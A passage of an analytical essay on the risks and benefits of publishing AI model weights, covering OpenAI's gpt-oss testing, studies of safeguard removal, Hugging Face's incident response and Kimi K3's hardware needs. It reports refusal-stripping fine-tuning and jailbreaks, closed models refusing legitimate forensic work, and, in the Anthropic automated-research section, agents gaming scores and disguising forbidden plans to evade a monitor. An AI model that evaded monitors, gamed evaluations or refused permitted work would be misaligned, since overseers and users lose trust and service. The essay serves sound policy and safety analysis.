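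It also assumes that a thief keeps the weights private, which the LLaMA and Miqu leaks give reason to doubt. Suppose one theft in five makes the weights public, and the public then gains only 2 instead of 6 because law-abiding users stay away. In the first example, with theft at 90%, the result moves from −1 to about −1.4. Keeping the weights closed looks a little worse because some thefts bring the harms of a release with few of its benefits. The correction is small here, but it would be larger if many other people could do serious harm with the model.

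The two sides disagree most about the chance of theft, and the evidence doesn't settle the question. RAND's experts disagreed so widely about theft by states that their estimates could support either 30% or 90%. Developers can also lower the chance by spending more on security. In the first row of the table, a company that reduced it from 90% to 30% would no longer have a reason to publish.

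## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the testing of a release that cannot be undone

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure how much harm other people could do with the model. It trained private copies to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, then tested them. OpenAI did not use this method, called worst-case fine-tuning, for AI research.

### The delay and the models

OpenAI postponed the release twice. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, 2025). On 11 July he wrote that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo, *OpenAI hits pause on its Meta killer*, 2025). His colleague Aidan Clark wrote that the model "can't be deprecated", meaning that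 OpenAI could not retire it later (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

OpenAI released two models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and runs on one data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI did its worst-case testing on the larger model.

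### Worst-case fine-tuning in biology and hacking

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe testing for an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That assumption is more about skill than money, because the larger model's training run took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

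Wallace and colleagues first trained the model further to remove its refusals. It then complied with almost every unsafe request and kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from security competitions. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its High threshold in both areas. For biology, they also compared them with those of three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

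In biology, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests. On that test, Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead, but o3 is ahead in OpenAI's model card, so the two were about level. The nonprofit SecureBio ran separate tests and found the fine-tuned model similar to o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

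Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level challenges the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, rather than from problems specific to security.

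OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also judged the marginal risk small, because on most biology tests some existing open model scored about as well. But gpt-oss would have looked more like an advance if OpenAI had released it a month or two earlier, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. SecureBio, which had only DeepSeek's model for comparison, found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead.

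However, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. Because the baseline for such comparisons keeps changing, they also advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed a draft of OpenAI's testing method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The reviewers had no say in whether to release the model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured the risk against a baseline that keeps changing, by its own rules and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks and published no comparable tests. Because competitors were also releasing such models, OpenAI's caution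 could do little to slow the spread of these abilities.

### What OpenAI tested for AI research

OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models on AI self-improvement. Its model card reports three benchmarks: fixing real software bugs, reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff, and replicating ten published AI research papers from scratch. All the models did about equally well at fixing bugs. On the staff's code changes, the gpt-oss models scored two points below o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Overall, o4-mini and o3, another closed model, remained ahead of the gpt-oss models.

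| Ability | Refusals removed | Extra training in the field | Result for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes | Yes | Level with o3 or below it; not High |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Below o3; not High |
| AI research | Yes | No | Below o3 and o4-mini; not High |

Wallace and colleagues give two reasons for leaving research out of the worst-case training. The model was not close to High, and further fine-tuning was unlikely to help much because the model's original training already included many software and research tasks.

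The hacking results give the second reason some support, because there too the model had already been trained extensively to work independently, and specialist training added little. Leaving out research was probably reasonable for gpt-oss, but it relied on a prediction that OpenAI did not test. Relying on the same prediction would be much riskier for a model just below the threshold, since a small improvement could take it over. Besides fine-tuning a model it downloads, a laboratory can also, for example, connect it to its own research code and past results.

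### What a worst-case research test would have to measure

Any worst-case test depends on who the developer thinks will use the weights. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that, before testing, developers should specify the attacker, including skill, money, organisation and time. The proposal covers weapons and hacking, but the point applies at least as well to AI research. The attacker OpenAI assumed, with a few million dollars, is much weaker than a laboratory with its own data centre.

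*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right standard. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It recommends judging an open model by what a group with skills, data and computing power comparable to a developer's could extract from it through fine-tuning. However, its list of risks leaves out loss of control, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than proprietary release does. Much of the concern about AI research ability falls under loss of control.

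A worst-case test would have to measure how much faster a well-equipped laboratory could improve its models by using the release candidate. It could give two similar teams the same hardware and the same goal, such as training a new model to a given standard. One team would use the best model that is already public, and the other would use the candidate, after its developer has trained it for research and built tools around it.

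speed-up = days needed with the best public model ÷ days needed with the candidate

If the first team needs 40 days and the second 32, the speed-up is 1.25. The developer would have to repeat the trial with different amounts of hardware, because a model that helps a laboratory with thousands of chips may do little for one with a few dozen. The developer should also let the second team use its new model for another round of research. If the second round brings a larger speed-up than the first, a test that stopped after one round would underestimate the danger.

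Such a test would be expensive, because the developer would have to do real AI research to run it, and somewhat awkward, because a successful trial would leave the developer with a stronger model and new methods to guard. The result would be only a lower limit on what recipients could achieve, since they have years to work with the model and the developer has weeks or months. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning quoted by Zhang, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

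The developer could first run a smaller test by training the model for research tasks that take a few days and checking whether it can finish them. If it can't, there is little reason to run the full trial. The original gpt-oss would very likely have failed this test.

### What a developer controls only when it releases a model

OpenAI chose to release the weights of a model weaker than its best ones. It removed some dangerous material from the training data, picked the release date, and could have kept the weights private if the tests had gone badly. A company can't make these choices when its weights are stolen, because the thief takes whatever version he can reach and would prefer the strongest.

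Some preparations carry over to a stolen model. If the developer filtered the training data, the thief gets a model trained on the filtered data. But a developer that expects to keep a model on its own servers has less reason to filter, because it can use monitoring and account controls instead. OpenAI reduced the share of biology in the training data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so someone who stole o4-mini would have got a model trained on more biology than the published one.

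Worst-case testing also creates new models that could be stolen. OpenAI's private versions of gpt-oss did not refuse requests and had extra training in biology or hacking, so they were more dangerous than the model it published. An intruder might have taken them while they were on OpenAI's servers. A version trained for AI research could be the one a rival laboratory wanted most. The developer should protect it accordingly and probably delete it after testing.

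The freedom to wait is also valuable when a release is permanent, because a closed model can be opened later but an open one can't be closed. Suppose the developer can either release now or test for a few more weeks and then decide. Let B₁ be the benefit lost by waiting, B₂ the benefit of having the model public afterwards, q the chance that the model is dangerous, and d the chance that the tests would reveal this. If the harm would come only after the testing period and nobody steals the model in the meantime, waiting is better when the harm H satisfies

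H > B₁ ÷ (q × d) + B₂.

With invented values of B₁ = 1, B₂ = 5, q = 5% and d = 50%, waiting is worthwhile if the harm is more than 45 times the loss from the delay. A catastrophe could easily exceed that threshold when the delay is only three weeks. If the tests catch only 5% of dangerous models, the threshold rises to 405 times. A delay is worth little unless the developer uses it to test for the danger in question. OpenAI could use its delay to learn a good deal about the dangers in biology and hacking, but less about those in AI research.

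### Why a release is permanent

If OpenAI had found a serious problem with gpt-oss in September 2025, it could have taken down the download page. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a developer can publish a safer version to make the old one obsolete. But people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. Each makes misuse easier because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can strip the safeguards and post the result for everyone who lacks the skill.

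A correction to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it. Honest users often will, so a new version can help with accidental flaws, such as a weakness many products inherited from the same base model. Someone deliberately exploiting a flaw will keep the old version.

This remedy is even less useful for research ability, because there is no flaw to correct. A laboratory is unlikely to replace a good research model with one that is worse at research. It would switch to a better one, but that would increase the danger.

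Developers can't see what people do with downloaded models either. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect sources of information, such as altered copies posted publicly and patterns of abuse on similar hosted models. These may reveal common kinds of fraud or hacking, but they would show very little about a laboratory that runs a model in its own data centre and uses it to train a successor, because the laboratory doesn't have to publish anything or use anyone else's servers.

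### How well built-in safeguards last

The only safeguards that stay with published weights are those built into the model. A developer can build one in by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found this over ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, with little loss of general performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure for biological dangers, but the figure seems to come from the same experiment.

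OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused the filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, which is about as capable in general, and compared the two. They did about equally well in biology, so cutting the data seems to have had no substantial effect. Halving the material is a mild measure, since a model can learn a lot from the half that remains. Casper and colleagues conclude from these conflicting results that filtering can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how a developer does it.

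Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute even the successful result. They took a filtered and an unfiltered model from that 2025 work, each with 6.9 billion weights, and retrained both on questions about biological hazards. The filtered model learned more slowly at first. But after they changed its weights without changing its answers, it learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered model (69.3% against 68.9%).

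Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may give little or no lasting protection, but their experimental evidence comes from one pair of small models, with three runs of each. On questions that were not in the retraining data, the filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, 54% against 60%, though even that gap is uncertain with so few runs. They also proved more generally that removing information from a model does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, so a developer can't certify a model as safe merely because the dangerous material has been removed.

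Defences added after training have done worse. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to four open models, then trained the models on harmful examples for longer than most earlier studies had. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. For one model, the defences made almost no difference to the final result under the most intensive training. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model. In some runs the model also lost general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

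Zloczower and colleagues varied little beyond the intensity and length of training, and a real attacker could try many other things. The developer must also choose its defences before release, after which an attacker can study the weights indefinitely. These defences may stop people with little skill or patience, but a laboratory able to do serious AI research would have both.

### Whether such safeguards could work for research ability

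Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. A developer could try to filter out AI research as a field by removing papers on machine learning and code for training models. The model would probably know less about the subject, but it would still learn programming, statistics and how to plan an experiment from other material.

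Someone who has the weights could also supply the papers that were filtered out of the training data. Tse and colleagues note that filtering limits what a model learns in training but doesn't stop it from using information supplied later. A terrorist group may not have good documents on how to make a weapon, but any AI laboratory has papers on AI and its own unpublished results, and its staff could put the relevant ones into the prompt or retrain the model on them.

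Defences added after training face a more basic problem. According to Zloczower and colleagues, all fifteen they surveyed try to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, because otherwise nobody would want it. To hinder AI research, a defence would have to suppress largely those same abilities. Some defences are meant to ruin the model if anyone trains it on harmful examples. But the examples that would make a model better at AI research are mostly good code and well-run experiments, so a defence triggered by them would also ruin the model for companies that wanted it to program better.

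A developer may still be able to take partial measures, such as leaving its own unpublished research methods out of the model or not training it specifically to run long experiments. This might make a published model somewhat less helpful to rival laboratories, though they could do that training themselves. For a model with strong research ability, the developer's most reliable safeguard is to keep the weights private or publish a weaker model.

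### Stolen copies are permanent too

A company can't recall or correct stolen weights either. What a thief does with them is also harder to track in one way, because people who download a published model often post their altered versions and describe their work, while a spy agency would do neither.

Control over model weights is harder to regain when more people have copies. If a single criminal has the weights, the police might seize his machines before he shares them, although they could not be sure he had no other copy. If a single state has them, other governments can at least negotiate with it about their use. After an open release, too many people have the weights for either approach to work.

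The developer decides whether to release a model's weights, so it can base that decision on test results. Tests can also reduce the damage from theft by showing which models need the strongest security, but only if the developer runs them before a theft. A developer that waits until it is planning a launch may test too late, and it may never test its best research model if it has no plans to launch it. It should therefore test a model's research ability as soon as the weights are worth stealing.

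## GLM-5.2 at Hugging Face and what release gives defenders and safety researchers

OpenAI tested how much harm attackers could do with gpt-oss, but defenders can download published weights too. In July 2026 Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models had refused the work. The case is good evidence that open release can help defenders of computer systems. It is harder to say how release affects defence when the dangerous ability is AI research, because software patches can't protect against a rival's faster progress.

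### How Hugging Face investigated the break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software to run the intruder's code on one of its machines. Over a weekend, the intruder collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real signals from routine noise, flagged the break-in. Staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, to work out what a swarm of agents had done.

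Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through their developers' commercial services. The analysis required sending large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the developers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Claude Opus and Claude Fable were among the models that refused, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. In hours instead of the usual days, it reconstructed the timeline and traced which credentials the intruder had touched. None of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left the company.

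At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, or whether they ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, so apparently only the defence depended on published weights. But another attacker could have used GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did.

Open weights helped Hugging Face because no outside filter could block its staff's requests and the data stayed on its own systems. A closed developer could also have provided unfiltered access by approving Hugging Face for security work in advance, but a hosted service would find it harder to offer the same privacy. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company is a leading distributor of open models, so it has some interest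 in defenders following this advice.

### What the same model does for everyone else

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI judged it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at these tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

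CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that required building a working exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

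The two results probably differ because of how the testers framed their requests. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse when someone states a criminal purpose and to help when the request looks like ordinary technical work. Hugging Face was able to use the model for much the same reason that SaferAI worried about it. CAISI also tested the model with its refusals intact, so its results understate what a determined person with the weights could get from it.

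Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point, since a patch protects everyone who installs it but many organisations install patches late. Closed models are vulnerable too. When the research group FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, it discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred, though those companies can fix the models they host.

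Other companies have tried to add protection with separate models. Mistral published Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, and Cisco published Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. A classifier placed in front of GLM-5.2 restrains users only if the operator running the model chooses to use it.

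### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies had signed by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories wanted to prevent restrictions on open models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

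The signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights they publish and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect attacks and rehearse responses. They also think openness may make AI safer, because many researchers can examine a published model, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

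They compare this to open-source software, where many programmers read and repair the code. The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can often find and correct a faulty line, but a fault in a language model is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read that way.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in a company post. He denied ever having advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argued that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American covid vaccine programme.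 He wanted models tested before release to settle such questions.

Amodei ranks public misuse second among his concerns. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He writes that whether such a government publishes its models is "irrelevant" to that danger, and that the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He therefore asks for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

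In Amodei's ranking, a state that steals a research model and hides it is the main concern, and criminals' misuse of a published model is the lesser one. But publishing a research model could also add to the main concern, because a government laboratory could download it and use it to build the secret model he fears. Amodei pays less attention to this possibility than to whether the government publishes its own weights. His emphasis on chips partly addresses it, since the laboratory would also need the hardware.

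Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, Hugging Face distributes the models, and start-ups can build products on them without paying a closed developer. The letter also defends distillation, which surprised Willison and benefits companies that train their models on other models' answers. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined later. Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban.

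Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Axios reported that critics including White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. The measures he prefers would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### Defence when the capability is research

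Google expects defenders to adapt to a stolen hacking model because they can patch the security holes it finds. Defenders have nothing comparable to patch when a laboratory uses a model to build better AI. A government that fears falling behind may see speeding up its own research with the same model as defence. But that doesn't make anyone safer from what the faster research produces, and it gives the first laboratory a reason to speed up further.

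Governments could also try to slow the research itself. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison summarised their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*). Pacing would require knowing who is running research models and on how much hardware. Publishing a model's weights makes this harder, because anyone with a data centre can then run the model without announcing it. A secret theft adds only one unannounced user, though that user may have a great deal of hardware.

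What remains is to use the available time to make powerful models safer and to prepare institutions for them. Publication helps here if it speeds up safety research enough. Suppose a dangerous system is C months of capability research away at the present pace, and making it safe would take S months of safety research. If publishing a research model speeds up these two kinds of work by factors of c and s, the safety work is ready in time when

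S ÷ s < C ÷ c.

Take C as 24 months and S as 20. Without publication, the safety work finishes four months early. If publication speeds up capability research by 1.5 and safety research by only 1.2, the dangerous system arrives after 16 months and the safety work is ready after nearly 17. If both speed up by 1.5, the safety work still comes first, but the margin shrinks from four months to less than three. Legislatures and treaty negotiators, who don't work any faster because a model is public, lose eight months of preparation in either case. (All these numbers are invented.)

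Publishing the weights looks better for safety if the developer itself is going to build the dangerous system first. The developer already has the model, so publication speeds up outside safety researchers and leaves the developer's own pace about the same, unless competition from rivals who now have the weights makes it hurry. The case for publication is weaker if a rival with weak safety practices is close behind.

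### Safety studies that need the weights

Researchers can see how a model answers through a hosted service, but with the weights they can also retrain it, alter its internal workings and test it again. Several studies discussed earlier depended on having the weights. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the 2025 result on filtered training data because they could retrain the models behind it. Zloczower and colleagues needed weights to show that built-in defences fail under longer retraining, and Brown and colleagues needed them to measure how far a thief could compress a model.

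Much other safety testing doesn't require the weights. The security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 by interfering with the written instructions that govern its replies. The jailbroken model gave recipes for chemical weapons and then wrote instructions for an assistant with even fewer restrictions, CBS News reported. Testers could try the same method on any hosted model whose instructions they can edit. Mindgard said it had alerted Moonshot but heard nothing back.

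The studies that did need weights mostly used small models, with 1.5 billion to about 7 billion weights. Companies have already published plenty of these, and none is close to replacing a research team. For such work to continue, developers need to keep publishing modest models, which is much easier to ask of them than publishing their best research model. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the strongest models, and outsiders would have no weights to experiment on.

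### Safety research by a model

A published research model could also do safety research itself. The best recent evidence that models can do this comes from an Anthropic study that used a closed model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and giving in to jailbreaks.

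Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature and the other agents' results, then wrote up a training method and submitted its code to a monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result:

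share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three tests would score 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give 28%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

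For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains were partial, and for excessive agreement with the user, the full set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap in the comparisons Chen and colleagues report.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the humans addressed, after about six hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

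The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the time they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan so the monitor wouldn't catch it. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that a model optimized more strongly for high scores could tamper with the evaluation itself, and that their results may not extend to safety problems that lack a reliable test.

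In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early, unreleased version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This may be the more important result, because it resembles the situation laboratories will face if each model helps to train the next. Only people with access to Anthropic's unreleased weights could have run this experiment.

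The main experiment needed target models whose weights the researchers could change, because some of the agents' methods edited the model's internals, but the researcher model did not have to be open. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost at most $960, plus the chips for training, and a university could pay that for hosted access.

The agents also work the way AI researchers ordinarily do. They read papers, propose a training method, try it and keep what scores best. A laboratory could replace the safety tests with tests of programming or research skill and use the same process to make a model more capable. Chen and colleagues expect that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. That would make s smaller than c, which counts against publishing a strong research model for the sake of safety research.

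### Checks on developers and warning to governments

Published weights let outsiders check what a developer says about its model. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's scores in science and mathematics. But on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's software ability to be significantly below even that of the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute a better version of the model.

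CAISI also tested closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but such tests are possible only while the developer is willing to help. Checks that the developer can't refuse are more useful, especially when the results are embarrassing.

The weights provide only partial evidence about AI research, though, because they don't show how much the developer's own work has sped up. METR had to go inside Anthropic to estimate that, and an open developer could publish all its weights and still keep that information private.

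Governments also learn from a release the minimum that their rivals can now do. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, CAISI rated its general ability about equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly warns that safeguards hardly impeded the institute's tests of recent open-weight models.

But the warning comes on the day everyone else gets the model, when it is too late to keep the weights from anybody. Testing before release would give governments time to act. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models for hacking risk did not cover open models, according to The Next Web, though early warning matters most for these. Amodei's proposal would cover both open and closed models, and he accepts that it would work only if China took part.

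### Whether vetted access would be enough

A developer can give selected outsiders access to a model without releasing its weights, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Through Project Glasswing, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. These researchers work with Anthropic, so they are reporting on their own company's programme while criticising a competitor's release. Z.ai also gave selected security partners its next model, GLM-5.3, before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

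| Benefit | With public weights | With vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Security work in an emergency | Available at once, and the data stays private | Available if the developer has approved the user beforehand |
| Studies that retrain or alter a model | Open to anyone with the hardware | Possible if the developer permits it on its servers |
| Safety research by the model | Available without a developer's permission | About as good, through a hosted service |
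| Checks on the developer's claims | Independent, but limited to what the model can do | Can include internal research data, on the developer's terms |
| Warning to governments | Comes with the release | Can come before the release |

Vetted access can therefore provide most of the benefits, but the developer decides who gets it. The developer may turn away a critic or a rival, or approve a hospital too late for it to respond to an attack. It can also limit what outsiders publish, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. A researcher without connections, or in a country the developer distrusts, may never get access. Some of the signatories' complaints about concentrated control therefore apply to vetted access.

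Developers and governments could reduce these losses. A public institute, rather than the company, could choose the researchers, the terms could allow them to retrain the model and publish unfavourable findings, and companies that run important systems could be approved before they need access. Few of these arrangements exist on any scale, and until they do, a promise of vetted access is a weaker substitute for publishing the weights than it appears in the table.

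The case for publishing the weights of a model like GLM-5.2 is fairly strong, at least with regard to research ability, since similar help is available elsewhere and many people benefit from having the weights. Its willingness to help with hacking and biology is a separate reason for caution. Vetted access is clearly better than publication for a model close to replacing a research team. Safety researchers can do most of their work through vetted access or on weaker open models, while a hostile laboratory would gain far more from the weights than from a supervised service.

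Early access also has less lasting benefit when the ability is AI research. Glasswing's users could fix the software they tested, and those fixes still protect it now that attackers have similar models. Safety researchers with a few months' head start could produce better tests and training methods, but the laboratory that later obtains the model would have to choose to use them.

An undiscovered theft provides none of these benefits. The thief may do safety research with the stolen model in private, but publishing the findings could reveal where the model came from. If the owner discovers the theft, it can warn its government, but the public gains nothing else. If the thief posts the weights, researchers can in principle study them, though law-abiding researchers may avoid them.

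## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as full and staged releases

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but running the largest ones takes far more hardware than most people have. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more cautiously, giving it to selected security partners first.

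### What it takes to use Kimi K3

Moonshot trained K3 to run with most of its weights stored at 4 bits each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). That gives the approximate size of the file:

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

Almost anyone can download that much, because it fits on a two-terabyte drive and would take about 31 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

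Running the model is harder, because the weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. A common data-centre chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least ten of them just to hold its 1,400 gigabytes of weights, and more for the working memory it uses as it reads and writes. A server with eight of these chips is too small. Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more chips, but its *Kimi K3* model card also lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as compatible, so one very large machine can apparently run the model.

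Renting 64 chips costs about $3,100 a day, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. Few individuals would pay that for long, but a company, a university department or a successful ransomware gang could. People with less money can use K3 through any company that hosts it. The host can filter requests and close accounts, as Moonshot can on its own service, but a user who dislikes one host's rules can look for another host.

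Altering the model takes more hardware than running it. The least demanding kind of fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals alone, so it needs only somewhat more memory. Retraining all the weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight by a common rule of thumb, because the training program stores several values for each one. For K3 that comes to 45 terabytes, or about 320 chips.

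Training a new model of the same kind is a much larger job. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, and a standard estimate of training work is six operations per active weight per token. If the training data ran to 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the work would be

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations.

One chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need 13 million hours to do the job. It would take 23 years on 64 such chips and 54 days on 10,000. A real laboratory would also need chips for experiments and failed runs.

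| Use of Kimi K3 | Approximate hardware | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Download it | A two-terabyte drive | Almost anyone |
| Run it | 10 chips at the very least; 64 or more recommended | Companies, universities, well-funded criminals |
| Fine-tune it fully | 320 chips or more | Specialist companies and large research groups |
| Train a comparable successor in two months | 10,000 chips | Leading AI companies and some governments |

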